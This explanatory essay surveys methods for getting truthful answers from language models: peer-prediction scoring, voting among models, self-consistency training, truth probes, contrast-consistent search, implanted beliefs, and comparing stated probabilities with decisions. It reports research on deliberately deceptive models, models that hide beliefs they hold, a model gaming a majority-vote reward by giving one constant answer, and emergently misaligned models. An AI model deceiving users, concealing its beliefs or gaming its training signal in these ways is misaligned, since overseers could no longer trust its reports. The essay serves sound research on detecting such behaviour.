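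where c is the respondent's probability that "yes" is correct. Every prediction therefore falls between the two shares, while the actual vote lands on one of them. If "yes" is correct, its vote exceeds the prediction, and if "no" is correct, the vote for "yes" falls short.

Votes and confidence alone aren't enough to reward honest answers. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which ideal respondents would vote the same way with the same confidence, although the correct answers differ. One question asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

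| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. On the 290 questions where the researchers also asked respondents how confident they were, the rule made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

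Some of these questions suited the rule unusually well. Every question about capitals named the largest city in the state, which is the clue that misleads people, and the researchers chose general knowledge questions on which the majority was wrong about half the time. The rule would have fewer mistakes to correct on an ordinary quiz.

When art professionals priced works, the surprisingly popular rule corrected the majority vote's tendency to undervalue expensive ones. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. Morris and Shin's average report gives too much weight to the public signal for the same reason. The surprisingly popular rule compensated by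 accepting a high price with only about a quarter of the votes.

The proof assumes a large crowd of honest respondents who agree about what the possible worlds look like, and whose private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Even under these assumptions, the rule finds only the answer that best fits the crowd's evidence. If nobody in the crowd had heard of Harrisburg, there would be no informed minority for the rule to identify.

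### When copying pays better than honesty

In the restaurant example, the diners could cheat by always saying "good". A different score removes that temptation. Suppose Ann's answer earns

log₂ P(Bob's answer | Ann's answer) − log₂ P(Bob's answer),

which is how much her answer improves the prediction of his. On average, this is the mutual information between their answers, measured in bits. If both always say "good", Bob's answer is certain with or without Ann's, and she earns nothing.

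But a respondent can still earn more by copying than by being honest. Suppose Ann and Bob answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. Each has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both are honest, they agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and each earns 1 − H₂(0.68), or 0.096 bits, where H₂ is the binary entropy. If both instead repeat a popular website that is right 60 per cent of the time and says "yes" as often as "no", they always agree, and each earns 1 bit.

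| | Bob is honest | Bob repeats the website |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| Ann repeats the website | 0.010 | 1 |

Two respondents who both copy the website's answer score about ten times as much as two who answer honestly, although that answer contains only about a tenth as much information about the truth as a private signal (0.029 bits against 0.278). Honesty is still an equilibrium, because Ann scores less if she copies while Bob is honest, but it is fragile. If she meets partners at random, and each pair's score depends on that pair's answers, copying gives her a higher score once about 8 per cent of the others copy. Better private information doesn't solve the problem, since two honest respondents who are each right 99 per cent of the time score only 0.86 bits, still less than two who copy.

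Gao and colleagues proved that the weakness is general. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and formatting, which look the same to everyone. The proof covers every payment rule that uses only the students' reports and doesn't require anyone to know the statistics in advance. For each such rule, there is a class in which all the students would be better off glancing than reading. If reading pays better in one class, glancing pays better in another where the two kinds of signal have swapped statistical patterns, because the rule uses only the reports. Reading also takes effort, which makes honesty even less attractive.

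The theorem proves that some classes are like this, but not that all are. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants told the truth under peer prediction, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

One remedy is to check a few answers against the truth. Suppose students grade essays, half of which deserve to pass. Students who read carefully grade 80 per cent of the essays correctly. Those who only glance at them are right half the time, but all get the same impression. Reading takes effort worth 0.06 points. A teaching assistant, who is always right, checks some of the essays, and students earn a point each time they agree with the assistant. They get a fixed reward for each unchecked essay. Reading adds 0.3 points to the expected reward for a checked essay, so it is worth the effort if the assistant checks at least 20 per cent of them.

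Paying students to agree with one another on the unchecked essays makes this worse. Glancers would always agree, while careful readers would agree 68 per cent of the time. The assistant would then have to check more than 61 per cent of the essays before a class of careful readers earned more than a class of glancers. Gao and colleagues prove that none of the peer-prediction rules they examined reduces the number of checks needed when added to spot checks in this way. When a student's answers are compared only with the assistant's, the student has no one to collude with.

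### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the mutual-information score to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer (the target) is, both before and after it reads another model's answer (the source). The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

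added up over all targets and experts. The expert can be much weaker than the models that answer, because it only has to predict text and never judges who is right.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how answers tend to go together. Under that assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. This doesn't contradict the example of Ann and Bob, because the theorem allows a model only to report its own answer or distort it, and distorting a signal never makes it more informative about other people's answers. The theorem does not cover cases where every model could instead repeat an answer from the same website. Gao and colleagues had already criticized earlier proofs for assuming that each respondent has only one signal to report.

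A second theorem relaxes the assumption of a shared prior. If the priors come from the same population and differ by a limited amount, honesty is close to an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts. A lie that exploits one expert's peculiar beliefs is then unlikely to work on the rest.

To test the method, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, and used an expert with 135 million parameters to score them. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy, without using correct answers as a reference. This worked better than training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model.

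Three of the four copies were honest, so an answer might have scored well just by resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues therefore also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different families. The method still worked when the expert was small. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The theorems also do not cover collusion.

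Qiu and colleagues suggest that weak experts work better because they can't solve the problem themselves and have to rely on the source's answer. A misleading answer therefore harms their predictions more and loses the source more points. But the results don't improve steadily as the expert shrinks. When Qwen2.5 7B gave the answers, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 80 per cent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44 per cent with a 3-billion one and 74 per cent with a 7-billion one. The researchers advise choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

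It also works much better in some subjects than others. The correlation between models' average scores and their average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues think that models may disagree less in their background beliefs about science. Another possible reason is that general knowledge has more popular misconceptions, which models could share as Ann and Bob share a website.

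### When language models vote

The simplest way to use agreement is to let models vote. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They took 25 answers per model and compared a majority vote with four other ways of combining them, including the surprisingly popular rule. None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer.

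The models predicted other models' votes much more accurately than they judged whether their own answers were right. On a set of mathematics problems, when more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Some pairs of models also agreed more often than chance when asked to pick a letter from A to D after reading a string of random characters, so shared knowledge can't fully explain their agreement.

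Some of the results are weaker than they look. On the questions about future events, individual models were right about half the time, so their answers contained little knowledge for any rule to extract. On the commonsense questions, voting appeared to cut the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 62.5 to 38.9 per cent. That would require the model's answers to be almost unanimous whenever the majority was right and fairly evenly split whenever the majority was wrong, so a scoring error seems more likely.

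The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose creators kept questions that leading models had failed. Only 35 had yes-or-no answers, and accuracy on them was as low as 5.7 per cent. A model that makes the same mistakes as those earlier models will do worse than chance on such questions, and so will a vote among similar models. This makes the questions a good test of whether voting can correct a shared mistake, but they give little evidence of how often models share one.

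The paper also gives two accounts of how the surprisingly popular rule performed on these 35 questions. The main text reports that the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80 per cent of the time, and concludes that the rule tends to pick the wrong answer. The appendix says that the rule produced large gains. Both could be true if the rule was right about 20 per cent of the time and the majority was right 5.7 per cent of the time. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the rule to each model's answers separately, it performed about as well as a majority vote, so there is little evidence that it helps.

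Shuo Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, also found that using models' predictions of one another's answers did not improve accuracy. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, though its probabilities had 21 to 32 per cent less calibration error. The serum seems to have made the panel less overconfident.

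Part of the explanation may be that the surprisingly popular rule is designed to correct a bias that models' votes may not contain. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) randomly shuffles the answer labels so that no option starts with an advantage. It estimates the models' predictions from how often their answers coincide across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. With two options, the rule then becomes a weighted vote in which a model counts for less the more often it agrees with the others. If errors are independent, the most accurate models agree with the others most often, so they get the least weight.

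Ai and colleagues reverse the weights and report that their rule generally beat a majority vote on tests of general knowledge, preferences between answers, and maternal health data. They also prove that no rule can beat a majority vote when the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent, so the improvement has to come from differences between the models. If models agree because they share mistakes, the rule could backfire by giving the most weight to the models that make the most common mistakes.

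### Why voting works on some questions

Agreement between models can still help identify correct answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer was correct for 36.7 per cent of the problems, while the answer that a panel of four models from different companies agreed on was correct for 56.7 per cent. No method of choosing could have scored higher, because none of the 12 solutions to the remaining problems was correct. The competition had only 30 problems, but the panel also raised accuracy from 65.4 to 72.6 per cent on 674 olympiad problems. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

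The other panel members may simply have been better at mathematics than Qwen. The panel answered 70 per cent of the competition problems correctly on its own, while Qwen solved 56.7 per cent at least once in 12 attempts. But Liu also compared panels of equal accuracy and found that those whose members made different mistakes did better.

Liu's formula for the rate at which all the models give the same wrong answer separates two reasons for it. The models may find the same problems difficult, and when they go wrong, they may make the same mistake. Let a be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors and s the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. For M models, the rate is

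s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all make the same mistake. The table gives the result for four models, each right 70 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Half of wrong answers are the common one (s = 0.5) | Only one wrong answer is possible (s = 1) |
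|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 12.3% |

No method that uses only agreement can detect cases where the models all give the same wrong answer, because they agree just as fully when they are right. In Liu's data, such cases accounted for none of the competition problems, 3 per cent of the science questions and 14.3 per cent of a broad multiple-choice test.

This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong must all agree. The formula therefore suggests that such questions are among the least favourable settings for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable. In an open mathematics problem, wrong answers can differ from one another, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. Krestnikov's small models picked out the right solutions for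 the same reason when errors in their training text were random. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to programs that check the answers, but Liu's panel had no such program.

Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. Letting them talk before they vote could make their mistakes more alike. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models change their stated beliefs after hearing from another model, then simulated populations of 10,000 that followed the same pattern. For four of the eight models, the simulated population became confident in false claims because each exchange pushed beliefs slightly towards agreeing with the claim. The simulation assumes that the pattern holds over many exchanges, so it is weaker evidence than the votes of real models.

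### Training a model on its own majority vote

In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced a method that uses a model's agreement with itself as a training reward. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one. Their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model roughly tripled its score on competition problems without being given any correct answers.

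Training a model to give the most common answer among its own responses can help on a particular problem if its mistakes are scattered, because the right answer can then win the vote and become more common. But if one mistake is more common than the right answer, training makes the model repeat that mistake more consistently instead of correcting it.

The vote also provides less information than the reported gains suggest. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, with several kinds of reward. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 27 when they rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, and 21 when they gave rewards at random. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of the Qwen model's improvement therefore seems to have come from abilities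 it already had, which training brought out regardless of which answers were rewarded.

A model trained for longer on majority votes can end up like the diners who always say "good". Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that this training at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but that performance later collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees a perfect match with the majority. A mutual-information score would not reward this, but it would still reward repeated mistakes that varied predictably from one problem to the next.

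### When a vote settles the outcome

Votes can also decide the official outcome of a bet. On Polymarket, if traders dispute a proposed result, holders of a digital token called UMA can settle it by voting, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their stake. The designers hoped that voters would converge on the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on. But the reward depends only on agreement, and a voter may also have bet on the result.

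In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Token holders settled it as "yes". The governments did not sign a deal until 30 April, but Ukraine had said earlier that it was ready to, so there was some room to argue about the word "agree". According to press reports, one holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but refused to give refunds.

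A block of that size can reverse a clear majority. If the other three quarters of the votes split 60 to 40 for "no", adding the block to "yes" gives "yes" 55 per cent of the vote. The press reports don't establish that the holder voted dishonestly. But a forecaster who took the question literally and gave "yes" a low probability would have received a large penalty, and a model trained on resolved Polymarket questions would have received "yes" as the correct label. To do well on that question, either would have had to predict how the token holders would vote.

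## How can a model's own beliefs be told apart from its picture of what others believe?

To forecast the market on the Ukraine minerals deal, a model needed one estimate of whether Ukraine had agreed and another of how the token holders would vote. If the model says only "yes", a listener can't tell which estimate the answer came from. Researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of estimate by reading models' internal activity and by comparing what models say with what they do.

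### Crossing truth with common belief

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false and record its activity for each one as a list of numbers. They then fit a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for true statements and low for false ones. But people usually believe the statements that researchers know to be true, so the probe may be detecting what people believe instead of what is true.

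Suppose truth and common belief agree on 95 per cent of 1,000 statements.

| | Widely believed | Widely disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | 475 | 25 |
| False | 25 | 475 |

A probe that reads only common belief gets 950 of these right. A probe that reads truth, but errs on a tenth of the statements in every cell, gets 900, so the wrong probe has the higher overall score. The problem shows up only in the 50 statements on which truth and common belief differ, where the first probe gets none right and the second gets 45. A useful test scores the four cells separately and includes many more statements where common belief is wrong than a random sample would.

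A model's own belief may differ both from the truth and from what the model thinks others believe. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect probe of its beliefs will mark that statement as true, and researchers who score the probe against the facts will count this as a mistake. They therefore need separate evidence of what the model believes, for example from how it acts or from what they trained it to believe.

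Researchers also have to decide whose beliefs count as common. For many subjects, the most frequent claim in a model's training text comes from textbooks and encyclopedias, so a probe could label every popular myth false and still be detecting the consensus of those sources rather than the model's own beliefs.

Truth probes also have more basic problems. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common probing methods did not transfer reliably between datasets and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. They also found a third internal signal, separate from the signals for true and false. A probe with only two possible answers has to label statements that produce this third signal as one or the other.

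### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn to reproduce any mistakes in them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into a pair, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question with "No". It subtracts the average activity of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true. If those probabilities are p₁ and p₂, training minimises

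(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise have a perfect score.

| Probability for "yes" | Probability for "no" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that follows common belief would give the Sydney question the third row, and one that follows the truth would give it the fourth. Both have zero loss, as does a probe for any other property that exactly one version of each pair has. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and found that when a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, CCS could find a probe for whether a statement agreed with that character.

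The method also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers usually use a few labelled examples to decide. But examples whose answers everyone knows will orient a probe of common belief just as well as a probe of truth.

Stricter consistency checks could rule out some of the alternatives. Suppose a third of people believe both A and B, a third believe only A, and a third believe only B. Most people then believe A and most believe B, but most reject "A and B". A probe that follows majority opinion would give contradictory answers on combined statements, though never on a statement and its negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts also worked on combinations, better with "and" than with "or". But it used subjects such as chemical symbols and Spanish translations, where majority opinion is probably coherent. The check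 would also fail to detect a human simulator, because a single sensible person who believes A and believes B will also believe "A and B".

### Models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models for which they knew how one speaker's answers differed from the truth. They trained 96 models, each on one of 12 kinds of question, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

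The researchers then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap each method recovered.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
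| Trained on correct labels, using pairs of answers | 75% |
| Trained on correct labels, using the question alone | 68% |
| CCS, using Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, using all questions, including Bob's | 15% |

The right answer could therefore still be read from the models' internals when they gave the wrong one. Probes on the middle layers found it most reliably, while results from later layers were less predictable. The last row is the most worrying, because CCS is meant for use when no one knows which examples to trust. Once the training examples included Bob's, CCS had a second prominent feature to find.

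Mallen and colleagues also found that a detector trained only on activity from Alice's easy questions could detect when Bob was answering, scoring 0.95 on the same kind of scale. Such a detector can flag an answer as possibly untrustworthy, but it does not supply a better one.

The experiment makes the task easier for probes in two ways. The training that taught the models Bob's errors also taught them the right answers, so their activity very likely encoded the truth somewhere. Bob's errors also follow an artificial rule triggered by a name, whereas a model learns popular misconceptions from a huge amount of text in which no name marks them as mistakes.

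### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on data designed to mislead them. They compared label-free methods to easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from simple labelled examples in the hope that it will work on difficult ones. The simple examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

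One method that needs no labelled examples is internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that let the model predict each label from the rest. In small tests, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on correct ones. However, labels recording what most people believe could also be consistent and easy to predict from one another.

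Canavan and colleagues used a substitute for this method that takes much less computation and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. The model labels a batch of examples, and its labels then serve as worked examples when it labels the next batch, for several rounds. The researchers also tested CCS and a related method that looks for the direction in which the model's activity differs most between the two versions of a question.

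Their first dataset contained a right and a wrong solution to each of many school mathematics problems. They then changed the prompt to attribute one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This is a balanced version of the two-by-two test, so a method that always followed the professor would score 50 per cent. The change lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A method that had been right 85 per cent of the time would lose ten points if it followed the professor on about two questions in seven. Adding exclamation marks to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two.

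The professor's effect has two possible explanations. The methods may have read the professor's opinion instead of the model's. Or the model's own belief may have changed, because a professor's opinion is normally good evidence and the model had no way to detect that the researchers had assigned this one at random. In that case, a probe that followed the professor was partly right about the model's belief.

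That explanation doesn't work for their second dataset, a set of political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly identified it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except a combination of many probes still sorted the statements by political leaning. In a third dataset, of comments from news sites, most methods that were asked to find sexually explicit comments did at least as well at finding toxic ones.

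In another test, where 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

The researchers had hoped combining probes or adding easy examples would solve these problems. They combined up to 256 probes, either using the probes' agreement with one another to decide how to count each one or giving more weight to those that did well on the easy examples. Some combinations helped on some datasets, but none was reliable. If many probes respond to political leaning, a vote among them will too, just as a vote among models keeps the mistakes they share.

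Easy-to-hard training is less exposed to misleading features in the difficult data because it never trains on that data. It scored 0.87 on the malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Its basic limitation for separating a model's own beliefs from its picture of other people's is that people get the easy examples right. Nobody is mistaken about whether 7 is larger than 3, so such examples can't train a probe to track truth rather than common belief.

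These results come from 2024 base models that answered without reasoning first, and the tests did not cover every available method. The researchers gave the label-free probes an advantage by using the correct answers to choose which end of each probe meant "true". A developer without correct answers would have to guess, and might never find out if the guess was wrong.

### What a model says and what it does

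A person's actions sometimes reveal a belief that their words don't. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test a model. They gave it information about a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same information and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

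Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, 18 of whom have it, and rules it out in the other 60, 12 of whom have it. In total, 30 patients have the disease, so the stated probability is right on average. But the disease is more than twice as common among the patients the model diagnosed (45 per cent) as among those it ruled out (20 per cent), so its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out.

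If a stated probability expresses everything the model believes about the disease, then once that probability is known, the model's decision should not further help predict who has the disease. The researchers prove that this condition holds for a broad class of roughly rational decision makers, whatever their preferences and however random their choices. Their second condition is that a higher stated probability should shift decisions towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill.

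All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the first condition. To measure how large the failure was, the researchers predicted which patients were ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. For DeepSeek-R1 and one of the GPT-5 versions, the margin of error included zero. Only one combination clearly failed the second condition.

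The decisions could carry extra information even if the models were hiding nothing. If a stated probability is a slightly noisy reading of a belief, the decision is a second reading, and the two together give a better estimate of the belief than either alone. Smolin and Wilder treat both this way. They asked models 16 questions about each case, covering kidney disease, a game of hidden identities, and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as all the remaining answers together did. So a capable model's stated probability seems to summarise whatever guides its decisions well, at least when the model has no reason to mislead. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass their test.

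Neither study recorded what most people would have thought about each case, so a model that relied entirely on common medical opinion could also have passed.

Games offer a more direct comparison, because researchers know what is hidden from each player. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the chosen word. They asked the models about the hidden facts and trained probes to predict those facts from the models' activity. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method.

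The researchers conclude that the models have accurate beliefs they don't report. But they trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe could have learned connections the model had never made. For example, a model's activity may contain a record of every bet, and a probe could learn from hundreds of games which bets usually go with a high card. The probe's output would then reveal something about the opponent's hand that the model hadn't worked out.

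A better test is whether the information affects the model's choices. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activity along the direction the probe had found, for example to make it "believe" that an opponent held a strong card. They then checked whether its play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent does hold one. This happened in about 70 per cent of trials in the repeated games, where chance would be 50 per cent, but the rate was close to chance for the smallest model in poker. So the models did use some of the information the probes detected, but not much.

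### Keeping a user's beliefs separate

A model's view of the facts can also distort its picture of what someone else believes. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested for this in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, they asked 24 models 13,000 questions about facts and personal beliefs. The newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether statements were true, but had trouble with false statements that began "I believe that".

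In a typical question, a user states a false belief and asks whether he holds it. The correct answer is yes, but the models often corrected the belief instead. The newer models recognised a third person's false beliefs about 95 per cent of the time, but the user's only about 63 per cent. They could therefore represent a false belief as someone else's. They may have failed more often with users because their training rewards correcting people who are wrong, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

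### Playing a character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came close to the two-by-two test by crossing whether a statement is true with whether a character would believe it. They had models play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and wrote 120 statements for each combination. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false statement that light travels through a substance called the aether. The comparison statements were also false and on similar topics, but he would have rejected them.

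The researchers made models adopt the characters through methods such as instructions, training on in-character answers, and character training. Character training is a more elaborate process that includes having the model describe itself as the character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, which become harmful in many ways after training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice.

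The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column shows how much a truth probe's score rose, on a scale where typical false statements average 0 and typical true ones average 1. The other columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it used the claim in later reasoning.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Used it in reasoning |
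|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play changed what the model said much more than what the probe read. The misaligned models were different. Their probe scores rose most for claims that denied or praised historical atrocities, and they stood by false claims more often than by ordinary truths. (The misaligned models' claims were not the same as the characters' claims, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.)

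The probe's scores also partly matched behaviour on individual claims. Models trained on in-character answers stood by about 7 per cent of the claims with low probe scores and 27 per cent of those with high ones. This suggests the probe measures something that affects behaviour, but its scores leave most of the variation unexplained.

The probe also responds to more than truth. After training on in-character answers, the false claims a character would accept scored 0.43. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement. The comparison claims scored similarly, so both kinds probably score high because they sound plausible.

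Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating claims a character would accept from claims he would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is only weak evidence that the model kept the character's opinions separate from the facts, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Although the experiment can distinguish Darwin's beliefs from the modern consensus, it can't separate that consensus from the model's own beliefs. Almost everyone today rejects the aether, so the true statements are also the ones modern people believe.

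### Giving a model a belief of its own

Implanting a false belief in a model can make it disagree with nearly everyone, which helps separate its own belief from its picture of what others believe. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents about baking cakes at 450°F. One of them, Qwen3-32B, sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then decided that 450°F was best, so it could represent what others believe while giving a different answer.

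Slocum and colleagues also tested truth probes on models with implanted beliefs. A standard probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But it often did the same when the researchers had only put a persuasive message in the prompt, even though models given such a message often dropped the claim when challenged. The probe may therefore detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which can differ from what the model would maintain under pressure. Instructions to play Darwin had little effect on Sturgeon's probes, which is harder to explain. Perhaps arguing for a claim affects a model differently from assigning it a role.

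In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

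If a probe catches a false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. One probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text. For the claims the probes missed, the researchers found no simple difference in the model's activity between what it had learned from the world and what they had made up.

### Does the model have a belief to find?

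All these tests assume that the model has beliefs of its own. One objection is that a base model, trained only to predict text, has none because it just simulates writers. It will continue the opening of a conspiracy website with conspiracies and the opening of an encyclopedia article with facts. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that even the behaviour of chatbots is best understood as role-play. On this view, a chatbot's stated beliefs belong to the character it is playing, and it is a mistake to ask what the model itself believes.

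Herrmann and Levinstein reply, as described earlier, that training a system to predict text doesn't determine how it does so. A playwright can write convincing speeches for both sides of an argument and still have an opinion. The experiments with Alice and Bob support a version of this reply, because probes read the right answers almost equally well whoever was speaking (0.867 for Alice and 0.862 for Bob). The models therefore had a standard of correctness that didn't depend on the speaker. But a record of what reliable writers usually say would also stay the same across speakers, so this doesn't show that the standard is the model's own belief.

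Other philosophers avoid the question of what is inside the model. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe a view called interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder found that highly capable models come close to meeting this condition in the three areas they tested, and that less capable ones do much worse. But a model that played a character consistently would also meet it, and the beliefs might then belong to the character.

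They also asked whether such beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Each model tended to give similar answers across conversations, but it also formed some views that were particular to each one. A question about what "the model" believes may therefore have no single answer when the evidence is uncertain.

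Herrmann and Levinstein's own conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use are harder to meet. Models often do well on accuracy. On coherence, Yamin and colleagues found that models' probabilities for a disease often did not match the average of the probabilities they gave once another detail about the patient was known. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's results count against uniformity. Sobotka and colleagues found weak effects when they changed a model's activity, which suggests that use is limited.

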